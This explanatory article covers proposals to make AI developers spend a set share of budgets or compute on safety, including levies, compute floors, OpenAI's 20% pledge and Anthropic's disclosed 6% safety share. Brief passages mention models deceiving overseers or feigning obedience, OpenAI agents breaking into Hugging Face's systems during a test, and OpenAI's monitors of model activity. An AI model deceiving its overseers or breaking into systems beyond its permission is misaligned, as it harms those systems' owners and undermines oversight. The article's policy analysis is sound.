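# Mandatory safety spending and compute levies for AI developers

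## What is a safety spending mandate, and how does it differ from a safety levy?

A safety spending mandate is a law that requires companies developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to devote a minimum share of their research budget or computing power to making AI systems less dangerous. A safety levy is a compulsory charge on those companies, or on the chips and computing power they buy, whose proceeds pay for safety work. Companies spend the money on safety themselves under a mandate, whereas a government or public fund decides how to spend the money raised by a levy.

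Both ideas are aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Researchers and policy groups have proposed several kinds of spending shares and charges since 2023. Similar percentages can apply to very different sums, so it helps to know first what these companies buy.

### What a frontier developer spends money on

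The largest cost is compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses.

Developers use compute mainly for research, which includes training models and running experiments, and for inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' requests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned sale of shares, gives an unusually close view of the split. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Anthropic's models cost at most another $0.64 billion. That leaves at least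 $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, for training, research and the company's own use of its models.

Little of an AI developer's research budget goes into the training run that produces a finished model. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training of models it released. The rest went to trial runs at smaller and larger scales, generating artificial training data, and basic research.

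Developers spend far less on staff than on compute. Two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they sold shares in January 2026. Based on Epoch AI's tabulation of those accounts, staff made up about 15% of Minimax's expenses in the first nine months of 2025, and research compute made up 45%. At Z.ai, staff made up about 23% of expenses in the first half of the year, and research compute 59%. Both companies are far smaller than Anthropic, so these proportions are only a rough guide to spending at frontier developers.

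Companies can also move compute easily between uses. Anthropic describes its own as "a single, fungible pool" and directs it to research or to customers as it sees fit. A law that fixes a share for safety therefore has to track how a company uses its chips over time, because the number it owns doesn't show how much of their compute goes to safety.

### Safety research and capability research

Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model when it produces an answer) and testing for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. Capability research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. The two compete for the same chips. *Safety Research and the Allocation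 of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of that competition, in which extra compute for safety has to come either from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research, which then advances more slowly.

Many projects advance both safety and capabilities. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes it safer and also easier to sell. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and proposes policy, expects most research to be a mixture of the two. Anthropic maintains that it must make AI more powerful in order to make it safer, according to The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models*. On that view, a good deal of capability work could count as safety work. Any mandate has to deal with this overlap, which is probably the hardest part of enforcing one.

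### Why compel anyone?

The argument for mandatory safety spending is that a developer pays for the chips and salaries and accepts the delay, while much of the benefit goes to others. The public and rival developers gain from a lower chance of catastrophe, and rivals can also copy any methods the developer publishes. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good and expect companies to supply too little of it voluntarily. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that moves compute into safety may release its next model later and lose customers to one that did not. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses the term "safety tax", which it credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, for the extra cost of deploying an AI system aligned with human values over an equivalent system without that alignment. (No government collects this "tax", and it is not a levy.) In *Anthropic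 Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. Anthropic has its own reasons for telling investors this, but the competitive incentive is real. A law that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of going first, at least among the companies it covers. The argument is weaker for safety work that developers already have a commercial reason to do. For example, customers do not want a model that deletes their files, so developers would try to prevent that without any law.

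### Four instruments

A spending floor is a legal minimum share of a developer's research budget that must go to safety. The developer pays for the work and chooses the projects and people. To enforce the floor, a regulator must know both the total research budget and the amount spent on safety, and ordinary accounts may not provide either figure in usable form. When Epoch AI tried to estimate what it cost OpenAI to run GPT-5, it had to assume that 40% of the company's stock compensation went to running models and the rest to research, and it called that split uncertain. A company subject to a floor would have an incentive to count less of its spending as research, since a smaller declared research budget would reduce the amount it must spend on safety.

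A compute floor sets the minimum as a share of the developer's compute. As with a spending floor, the developer pays and keeps control, but the total is easier to establish. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) points out that large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips in power-hungry data centres, which are hard to hide, and that quantities of compute can be measured, reported and verified in a way that data and algorithms cannot. The safety share is harder to measure. The AI Futures Project suggests a floor of 25%. Under its proposal, auditors would mainly check that a developer publishes the code and results of its safety compute, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to judge the purpose of each experiment. Developers could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. The resource would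 then leave the company, as it would under a levy, but the company would still have a say in who receives it.

A safety levy is a charge whose proceeds are earmarked, meaning that the law reserves them for safety work. The law sets the levy base, the quantity charged: chips bought, compute used, revenue, or tokens sold (a token is the unit of text, roughly a short word or part of one, by which developers price the use of a language model). Whoever is legally liable pays first, though a developer may pass some of the cost on to customers, and a chip seller may pass it on to developers. A public body or an independent fund chooses the projects. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones ends a 2025 paper on how much to spend against AI risk by asking whether a tax on GPUs, the chips most used for AI, should fund safety research. To collect the levy, a regulator only needs to measure the base,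 but the body awarding the money must still define safety work to decide which applicants deserve a grant.

A corrective tax, which economists also call a Pigouvian tax, may look the same as an earmarked levy to the developer paying it, but its purpose is to make the company pay for the harm its activity causes others, so that it does less of the activity or does it more carefully. The government may spend the proceeds on anything, since the tax works by making the activity more expensive. The right rate is much harder to determine than for an earmarked levy. A legislature can set a levy's rate by asking how much money safety research needs, whereas the rate of a corrective tax depends on how much expected harm each extra unit of compute or revenue brings, and nobody agrees on that figure. A flat tax on all compute also falls as heavily on safety experiments as on capability experiments.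 Exempting the safety experiments would require a definition of safety work, which a levy on compute otherwise doesn't need at the point of collection.

A legislature could use one charge for both purposes by taxing compute at a rate meant to reflect the danger and reserving the revenue for safety research. However, the rate that best reflects the danger would raise the amount researchers can use well only by coincidence.

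### A pledge, a call and a legal duty

The same percentage can appear in three kinds of statement with very different force. One is a pledge, in which a company commits itself. In 2023, OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to aligning AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI chose both the figure and the wording. Because the promise counted only compute already secured, it covered a fixed amount, which would be only 10% of the company's total if that total later doubled.

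A call for safety spending is a non-binding recommendation from outsiders to companies or governments. In 2024, for example, Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A legal duty must be imposed by a legislature or an authorised regulator, and it comes with a definition of what it covers, someone to check compliance and a penalty for falling short. The AI Futures Project's compute floor is a draft of such a duty, labelled "tentative proposals", and is not binding unless a government adopts it.

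### An invented developer

Suppose a developer has annual revenue of $20 billion and spends $15 billion a year on compute, of which $9 billion is for research and $6 billion for serving customers. Its annual research and development (R&D) budget is $12 billion, made up of the $9 billion of research compute and $3 billion for staff and other costs. It would be a mid-sized frontier company by the standards of late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of that year.

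| Measure | Applied to | Amount a year | Who decides how to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending floor of one-third | R&D budget, $12bn | $4bn | The developer |
| Compute floor of 25% | All compute, $15bn | $3.75bn | The developer |
| Levy of 1% on revenue | Revenue, $20bn | $0.2bn | A government or public fund |
| Levy of 2% on compute spending | All compute, $15bn | $0.3bn | A government or public fund |

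The spending floors commit 12 to 20 times as much money as the levies, but the developer keeps control of that money. A levy on revenue would need a rate of 20% to raise $4 billion from this company.

The compute floor is the stricter of the two, although they look close, because it covers only chips and safety research also needs staff and other inputs. If it needs them in the same proportion as the company's other research, $1 for every $3 of compute, then $3.75 billion of safety compute requires another $1.25 billion of spending, for a total of $5 billion. The size of the compute floor also depends on which compute is counted. A floor of 25% of research compute alone would require $2.25 billion of safety compute instead of $3.75 billion.

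Not all of the money bound by a mandate is new spending. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how they allocate compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate, which covers one week of that month. If the invented developer devoted the same 6% of its research compute to safety, it would already be spending $0.54 billion, and the compute floor would require a further $3.21 billion.

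The floor's effect on the pace of AI development depends on where the developer gets that $3.21 billion. It could take all of it from capability research, which would shrink from $8.46 billion to $5.25 billion. It could instead cut the compute that serves customers from $6 billion to $2.79 billion and leave capability research untouched. Or it could keep both at their current levels and buy more chips, but its total compute bill would then have to rise to about $19.3 billion, because the floor grows with the total. The AI Futures Project rules out most of these choices by pairing its 25% safety floor with a second minimum, 70% of compute for outside customers. Together, the two minimums would leave the invented developer $0.75 billion for capability research, less than a tenth of what it spends now.

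A developer might also close part of the gap by relabelling existing work as safety without changing it. If it could reclassify $1 billion of its present research compute, the floor would move $2.21 billion into safety work instead of $3.21 billion. Relabelling would not reduce the levies in the table, since the company owes the same $0.2 billion or $0.3 billion whatever it calls its research. But the levies raise much less, and whether that money adds to safety work depends on how the fund spends it and whether the developer cuts its own safety budget in response.

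## Who has called for a fixed share, and what exactly did they ask for?

In October 2023, shortly before the first international AI Safety Summit in Britain, two groups of scientists called for one-third of AI research and development to go to safety. They worded the request differently, and neither group asked for a law to enforce it.

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, published on 24 October 2023, called for a fixed share. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to found deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, wrote it with 22 others, including the economist and psychologist Daniel Kahneman. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which had brought Chinese and Western scientists together near Oxford that month, issued a second call a week later. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint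 Strategy* (2023) gives this IDAIS-Oxford statement in English and Chinese. Six of the statement's 19 signatories, including Bengio, had also co-written the earlier paper, so the two calls are not independent.

In May 2024, *Science* published a revised version of the October paper as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which kept the one-third figure.

| Text | Who should spend | Share of what | What counts |
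|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 paper | Major tech companies and public funders | At least one-third of their AI R&D budget | Safety and ethical use |
| IDAIS-Oxford statement, developers | Leading AI developers | At least one-third of their AI R&D | AI safety |
| IDAIS-Oxford statement, governments | Government agencies | "At least the same proportion" | Academic and non-profit research on AI safety and governance |
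| *Science* version, May 2024 | Major tech companies and public funders | At least one-third of their AI R&D budget | Safety and ethical use |

### What the wording changes

The phrase "major tech companies" covers firms whose AI research includes much besides frontier models, such as software for ranking advertisements. It could also miss a small company that trains very capable models, such as Anthropic in 2023. The IDAIS-Oxford statement's phrase, "leading AI developers", fits frontier developers better.

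Counting "ethical use" towards the one-third share makes it easier to reach. Bengio and colleagues worried about misinformation and algorithmic discrimination as well as loss of control over AI systems. They argued that present and future harms often have similar causes and solutions, so society need not choose which to address. A company could therefore count work on removing racial bias from a loan-scoring system towards its third. Under the IDAIS-Oxford wording, it would have to argue that such work is AI safety.

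The English and Chinese versions of the IDAIS-Oxford statement also differ. In the English version, developers would commit one-third of their AI R&D to "AI safety". The Chinese text, as printed by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, specifies at least one-third of R&D funds and limits their use to safety research. The cost of running safety filters on a product already in use might count under the English wording but would be hard to count under the Chinese.

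For governments, "the same proportion" most naturally means one-third of what they spend on AI research. A government that spends $3 billion on AI research would then give $1 billion to universities and non-profit groups. But the signatories could also have meant that governments should match companies' ratio of safety research to other research, and they did not say which budget to use. None of the three texts defines an R&D budget, so it is unclear whether chip purchases count. That matters a great deal for companies that spend most of their research money on compute.

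### A call on companies, without a legal duty

The IDAIS-Oxford signatories called on developers to make a "minimum spending commitment" themselves, so they were asking for a pledge, although the phrase sounds like a spending floor. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists IDAIS (2023) as "enacted" and as applying mainly to governments. Here "enacted" means only that a multinational initiative adopted the statement. No legislature has passed it.

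Both groups did want governments to require other measures. The signatories of the IDAIS-Oxford statement recommended mandatory registration of models above a certain capability level, independent audits, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crosses defined red lines. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require incident reporting and monitor supercomputer use. In a policy supplement to their paper, they also called for licensing and for power to audit and pause AI development, according to BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* (2023). The one-third share appears in a different part of the paper, on the direction of research.

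Press coverage could blur this distinction. A report in the trade magazine Carrier Management (2023) opened with the one-third recommendation and soon after quoted "Governments should also mandate that companies are legally liable" for foreseeable harms. Coming after the recommendation, "also" could suggest that the authors wanted governments to mandate the spending share too.

Bengio and colleagues expected the law to increase safety spending indirectly. They compared AI companies to manufacturers that save money by releasing waste into rivers and leave society to deal with the consequences. They proposed safety standards that depend on what a model can do, and liability for harms that a developer could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. They wrote that these measures would "create much-needed incentives to invest in safety". A developer under such rules would spend whatever it needs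 to meet the standard or avoid being sued, which might be more or less than a third of its budget.

### Why one-third?

Bengio and colleagues justified the figure by saying that the stakes are high and that safety funding should be "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". Neither reason implies one-third specifically. If a company spends a third of its R&D budget on safety and the rest on capabilities, capabilities get twice as much. The two are equal only if another third goes to something else, such as turning finished models into products. Bengio and colleagues may have meant "comparable" loosely.

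They made a better case for setting money aside than for the amount. Humanity was spending vast sums on making AI more powerful, they argued, and far less on making it safe. They also listed five research problems, some of which more capable AI was unlikely to solve on its own:

- More capable systems get better at exploiting weaknesses in oversight, for example by producing false but convincing answers.
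- AI systems behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations.
- Researchers cannot yet understand the inner workings of large models and have to test them by trial and error.
- Developers discover some dangerous abilities only during training, or well after a model's release.
- Future systems may fail in ways that researchers had so far seen only in theoretical models, such as pretending to obey.

If ordinary progress solved these problems, there would be little reason to reserve a budget for them. But the list doesn't include how much the work would cost. The *Science* version added references to two surveys of published research on AI safety. Such surveys can show that safety gets little attention now, but not that a third is the right target, which would require a model of costs and benefits.

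Co-author Dawn Song said in the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* that she wanted "dedicated resources" so that safety work could keep pace with AI development. Setting safety spending as a percentage of a company's AI budget makes it grow automatically whenever that budget does.

Bengio and Hinton may at first have wanted more than a third. Hemmadi (2023), in *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement, spending on AI safety*, wrote that the two had previously argued for a ratio "as high as one to one", but he named no speech or article. If the ratio compares safety with capabilities, safety would get half of a research budget split between the two. The invented developer with a $12 billion R&D budget would then spend $6 billion on safety instead of $4 billion.

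Bengio's statements to American officials that summer contain no such ratio. In July, he asked a Senate subcommittee for investment "on par with past efforts such as the space program or nuclear technologies" (*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, 2023). In an August submission to the National AI Advisory Committee, he called for "massive investments" (*NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio*, 2023).

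In August, Bengio also had different recipients in mind. He wanted governments to expand funding for academic safety research and to provide most of the money for a network of independent non-profit laboratories that would prepare defences against dangerous AI systems. In the testimony he had said the laboratories should be independent so that national and commercial interests would not compromise the work. Under the October call, companies would do much of the safety research themselves. The earlier plan is closer to a safety levy because developers would not control the research, although Bengio did not propose charging them for it.

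### From money to compute, and from a constant share to a condition

Some developers and policy groups have set the share in compute instead of money. OpenAI pledged 20% in July 2023, and the AI Futures Project later proposed a floor of 25%. Both percentages stay the same however dangerous the developer's current research is.

In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed moving resources only when research becomes dangerous enough. It was responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to "pace" automated AI development, or control how fast AI systems take over the work of improving AI. IFP considered "pacing" too vague to be a policy and suggested a two-step definition.

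The first step is to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and to set thresholds for them. IFP had three dangers in mind. New abilities, such as in biology, could arrive faster than defences against them. Models could improve faster than the methods for controlling them. A company that keeps its best models for internal use could gain a large advantage over everyone else.

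Once a company crosses a threshold, the second step is to encourage it to move compute and skilled staff out of the risky research. The company could use them to serve customers and develop new applications, which spreads the benefits of existing AI. It could also use them for research that makes further automation safer, either by improving the models or by strengthening society's defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

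Bengio and colleagues had suggested a similar condition in 2023 for safety measures rather than budgets. They wanted companies to make "if-then" commitments, stating in advance what precautions they would take if they found specific dangerous abilities in a model. IFP applies the same logic to compute and staff.

The effect on safety research is much less certain than under a fixed share. Suppose the invented developer has $0.54 billion of safety compute and uses $3 billion of its $9 billion of research compute for automated research that crosses a threshold. If it moves the whole $3 billion to safety, its safety compute rises to $3.54 billion, or about 24% of all its compute, close to the AI Futures Project's floor. If it uses the $3 billion to serve customers instead, safety stays at $0.54 billion, or under 4%. Both choices fit IFP's definition of pacing, because each takes resources away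 from the dangerous research. A company would probably prefer to serve customers, since they pay. A company that stays below the threshold doesn't have to move anything.

IFP's proposal is also further from a legal duty than a compute floor would be. The report and its shorter version, Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, both use the word "incentivizing". IFP recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Department of Commerce, write guidelines on thresholds and on the right balance between capability research and safety techniques. Crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources. IFP states that the automation of AI research does not yet justify this step, and it does not ask companies to commit to the guidelines.

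IFP is cautious partly because the evidence is mixed. Anthropic's own tests suggested that AI capabilities began improving faster with its Mythos models, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. IFP therefore prefers measures that would cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its dangers never arrive.

### Should a developer wait for a threshold?

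A permanent one-third share does badly on the first half of IFP's test, because it costs the hypothetical developer $4 billion a year whether or not the danger arrives. It could still pass the second half if the research is useful anyway. Bengio and colleagues expected it to be, because they thought safety investment would help with present harms as well as future ones. That argument is convincing for work on unpredictable model behavior, which already harms customers, but less so for research on failures that may never occur, which is probably the research companies would neglect without a mandate.

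The main argument against waiting is that safety research takes time. Bengio and colleagues wanted preparation for the largest risks "well before they materialize", and several of their five problems need breakthroughs that a company can't produce at short notice. IFP itself warns that automated research could speed up AI progress quickly and with little warning. A developer that begins its main safety effort at the threshold may be running its most dangerous systems before that effort produces any results. Stopping the risky research would allow some more time, but only if the company actually stops and its rivals do too.

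IFP proposes preparing now in other ways, such as building better defences against cyberattacks and engineered viruses, and developing technology to check how companies use their chips. None of its 23 recommendations sets a minimum for safety research inside companies. It does suggest that CAISI sign contracts with frontier developers to support priority research, including by subsidising compute for their alignment teams. That would put more compute into safety before any threshold is reached, but taxpayers would pay for it.

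A conditional rule also depends on outsiders knowing when a company has crossed the threshold and how it used its compute afterwards. IFP wants companies to publish how they divide compute between training, other research and serving customers, but it opposes a legal requirement to do so. It also proposes letting CAISI's staff see the figures from inside the companies. Without that access, the government would have to rely on what each developer chose to disclose.

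## What do developers spend on safety now, and have their pledges held?

A spending or compute floor would change little at a company that already meets it, so its effect depends on what developers spend now. The most specific public figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in one week of July 2026 went to safety. The best-known pledge is OpenAI's, made in July 2023, to give 20% of its compute to a safety team. People familiar with the team said in 2024 that it never got close to that much.

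### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's sample week ran from 13 to 20 July. Anthropic counted work such as alignment, interpretability and evaluations as safety, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo de la IA* (2026). It counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A broader definition of safety would therefore have produced a higher safety figure.

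If safety received 6% of the $5.93 billion or more that Anthropic spent on research and internal compute in the first half of 2026, safety compute cost roughly $0.36 billion. That is 4% of Anthropic's total compute bill and about 2% of the $16.3 billion in revenue that The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports for the same period. The AI Futures Project's proposed floor of 25% of all compute would have required $2.24 billion, about six times as much.

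The sum has probably grown since. Anthropic's compute bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, and if the proportions stayed the same, about $0.4 billion of that went to safety.

Safety received a larger share, about 12%, of the compute used in research by AI agents. Since only 6% of all research compute went to safety, agent-led research can have used at most half of the total. If it used a quarter, for example, only 4% of the rest went to safety. Anthropic could truthfully have reported either 6% or 12% as its safety share.

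Compute figures also leave out staff costs, which could be large. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus. If a tenth of them worked on safety at an average cost of $1 million a year (both numbers are invented), they would cost $0.53 billion a year, compared with about $0.7 billion for safety compute at the early-2026 rate.

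The draft prospectus that Reuters reviewed gave no figure for Anthropic's safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear. Mowshowitz thinks the public version plays down Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. A company selling stock has a reason to do that, and a company calling for slower AI development has a reason to publish a high safety share, so neither document is neutral evidence.

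Some costs of safety never appear as safety spending. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its Astra model for two weeks in the summer of 2026. Such delays may cost a company more than its safety researchers do, but would not count toward a spending floor.

### Why outside estimates differ

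There is no standard way to calculate how much a developer spends on safety. Outsiders have mostly counted papers or staff, or guessed at budgets.

Papers are the easiest to count. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found that safety made up about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022. That figure covers the whole field, including universities, so it is weak evidence about any one company. Counting a single company's papers can overstate safety's share of its work, because companies have less reason to keep safety findings secret than methods that improve their models. A developer could publish as many papers on safety as on capabilities while spending 20 times as much on capabilities. Paper counts also give a small theoretical study the same weight as an experiment that used thousands of chips.

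Staff counts come closer to measuring effort, but they depend on who counts as a safety researcher. In August 2024, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had been working on the long-term risks of advanced AI remained at the company. His count would leave out most of the people who test products for misuse or build filters. Headcounts also don't show how much compute each researcher can use, and a safety team without compute may get little done.

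Guesses at safety budgets give dollar figures, often on thin evidence. EA Crux Project's *Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, an undated web page, puts safety at 5–8% of Anthropic's spending, or $400–700 million a year, and at 1–3% for competitors. It lists safety separately from training compute and staff, although safety research spending goes largely to compute and staff, so it may count some money twice. It also assumes about 2,500 employees, fewer than half the number at the end of September 2026. The estimate for Anthropic happens to be close to what the July figure implies, but that doesn't make the estimate for competitors more reliable.

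In an economic model, Gan assumes that a developer at full speed gives 5% of its total compute to safety, 50% to capability research and 45% to customers. Gan chose the 5% for a worked example, so it shouldn't be cited as a measurement.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes its method for estimating how much computing power OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI each use for research and for inference. The compute a company uses can differ from what it owns, because some developers rent most of their chips. These estimates give the total from which a compute floor could be calculated, but not the share used for safety.

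### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve the main technical problems of controlling superhuman AI within four years, and OpenAI pledged 20% of "the compute we've secured to date" to the work over that period.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI dissolved the team that week and moved its work into other research groups. Later that month, Fortune reported that the company's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%. Fortune relied on unnamed people familiar with the team, but Leike's public complaint supports the claim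 that the team had trouble getting compute.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to Leike that the company had "a lot more to do" and was committed to doing it. In July 2024, five US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. On 1 August, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources "to safety efforts across the entire company", as it had said the previous July.

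Altman's version differed from the original promise, which covered only research on aligning superhuman AI and applied only to compute secured by July 2023. His covered safety efforts of every kind, which could include filters on products already on sale. If Altman meant 20% of all OpenAI's compute, including chips bought later, his version was much larger. But OpenAI could also meet it more easily, because nearly any safety activity could count towards the total.

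### Why nobody outside could check it

The wording of the 2023 pledge left OpenAI free to decide almost everything that an outsider would need to know:

- **The total.** OpenAI did not say how much compute it had secured. The word could cover chips it owned, chips it rented or chips that a supplier had agreed to deliver later.
- **The unit.** A fifth of the chips, a fifth of the hours they run and a fifth of their cost can be three different amounts, because newer chips do more work per hour and per dollar.
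- **The timing.** "Over four years" set no minimum for any one year.
- **The purpose.** OpenAI would decide which experiments counted as superintelligence alignment.
- **The proof.** OpenAI did not promise to report its progress or let an auditor check it.

The timing alone could hide a large shortfall. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and could use them for four years. It would have 400,000 chip-years of compute, and the pledge would cover 80,000 of them. OpenAI could provide 20,000 chips in each of the four years, or none for three years and 80,000 in the last. Both plans would satisfy the wording, but a researcher who needed chips in 2024 would get nothing under the second.

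The fixed amount would also become a smaller share as OpenAI grew. If its stock of chips doubled every year, from 100,000 in the first year to 800,000 in the fourth, the promised 80,000 chip-years would be about 5% of the four-year total. If OpenAI spread them evenly, safety would get 20% of the chips in the first year and 2.5% in the last, when the models would presumably be most dangerous.

The 2024 reports show that the team created to use the pledged compute did not get it when it asked, and that OpenAI closed the team after ten months. They do not prove that OpenAI broke the literal terms of its pledge, which run until July 2027, but its failure to support the team matters more to anyone deciding whether to rely on voluntary pledges.

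Outsiders can judge a promise more easily when it concerns something they can see. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* reports that an August 2025 study put their average compliance at 69%, with individual companies ranging from 50% to 83%. That record is mixed. Nobody could score OpenAI's compute pledge in a comparable way without access to the company's records.

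### Money for research outside the companies

Developers have also funded outside safety research, though the sums are small. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund for independent researchers. It began with just over $10 million from the four companies and several philanthropists. That December, OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, announced $10 million in grants for outside alignment research. In February 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute.

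*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion, citing leaked accounts that the Financial Times verified. The table compares the gifts with that figure, and Anthropic's gifts with Anthropic's revenue. It also includes two much larger commitments that are easy to mistake for safety funding.

| Commitment | Announced | Amount | Main purpose | Compared with revenue |
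|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | Just over $10m | Safety research | 0.08% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue |
| OpenAI and Schmidt grants | December 2023 | $10m | Alignment research | 0.08% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue |
| OpenAI gift to the Alignment Project | February 2026 | $7.5m | Alignment research | 0.06% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue |
| OpenAI Foundation grants | March 2026 | $1bn over a year | Health research, effects of AI on jobs and mental health | 7.7% of OpenAI's 2025 revenue |
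| Anthropic commitment | In its October 2026 prospectus | $200m | Economic and social effects of AI | 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue, first half of 2026 |

OpenAI took in $7.5 million about every five hours in 2025. The comparison with the 2023 gifts is somewhat unfair, since the companies were much smaller then and other donors supplied part of the money. Even so, a 1% levy on OpenAI's 2025 revenue would have raised about $130 million, 13 times the AI Safety Fund's opening total.

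The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Its $1 billion pledge followed an October 2025 promise of $25 billion with no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Both pledges are meant for similar causes, mostly outside technical safety research. The money comes from the foundation's own wealth, not the company's research budget. That wealth is mainly a stake in OpenAI, which the company valued at $130 billion in October 2025. The nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 2024.

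Anthropic's $200 million is for work with governments on how AI changes economies and societies, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports. That research may be valuable, but it won't make a model less likely to deceive its operators, so it would not count toward a spending floor limited to safety research.

### What companies have promised since July 2026

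During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of compute for outside researchers to build defences. OpenAI had not publicly agreed when Jacobs wrote *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment, which would weaken the case for such a large industry response.

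In August, OpenAI announced a new 20% figure unrelated to the 2023 pledge. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported it as the extra compute needed for new safety monitoring. The Spanish technology site Xataka ran a headline that AI companies were already devoting 20% of their resources to alignment problems, but its article, *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, explained that OpenAI was not giving 20% of its chips, budget or researchers to alignment. The monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, and the amount varies with the task.

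OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that use little compute and examine the model's internal activity token by token. They pass suspicious cases to AI agents, which investigate and decide what to do. OpenAI requires this monitoring for some training runs and tests of its stronger models, and for all inference with Astra. Even if OpenAI monitored every computation it runs, at 20 units of monitoring per 100 units of other work, monitoring would take only a sixth of the total (20 out of 120).

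Monitoring could still distort a comparison of safety budgets. Suppose the invented developer with a $15 billion compute bill monitors $5 billion worth of inference at a 20% overhead. The monitoring costs $1 billion, while the developer spends $0.54 billion on compute for safety research. Counting monitoring as safety work would nearly triple its safety compute without adding any research. Monitoring may well prevent serious harm, but it mainly catches bad behavior by existing models, and developers need research to build models that behave better.

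Companies have also promised more openness. In September, OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised behavior by its models. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that will work with access to its internal systems. California sued the company that same week, alleging that it put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its safeguards for each stage of a model's life, including isolated test environments, alignment tests and monitoring. A company can adopt these practices without reserving any fixed share of compute or staff for safety research.

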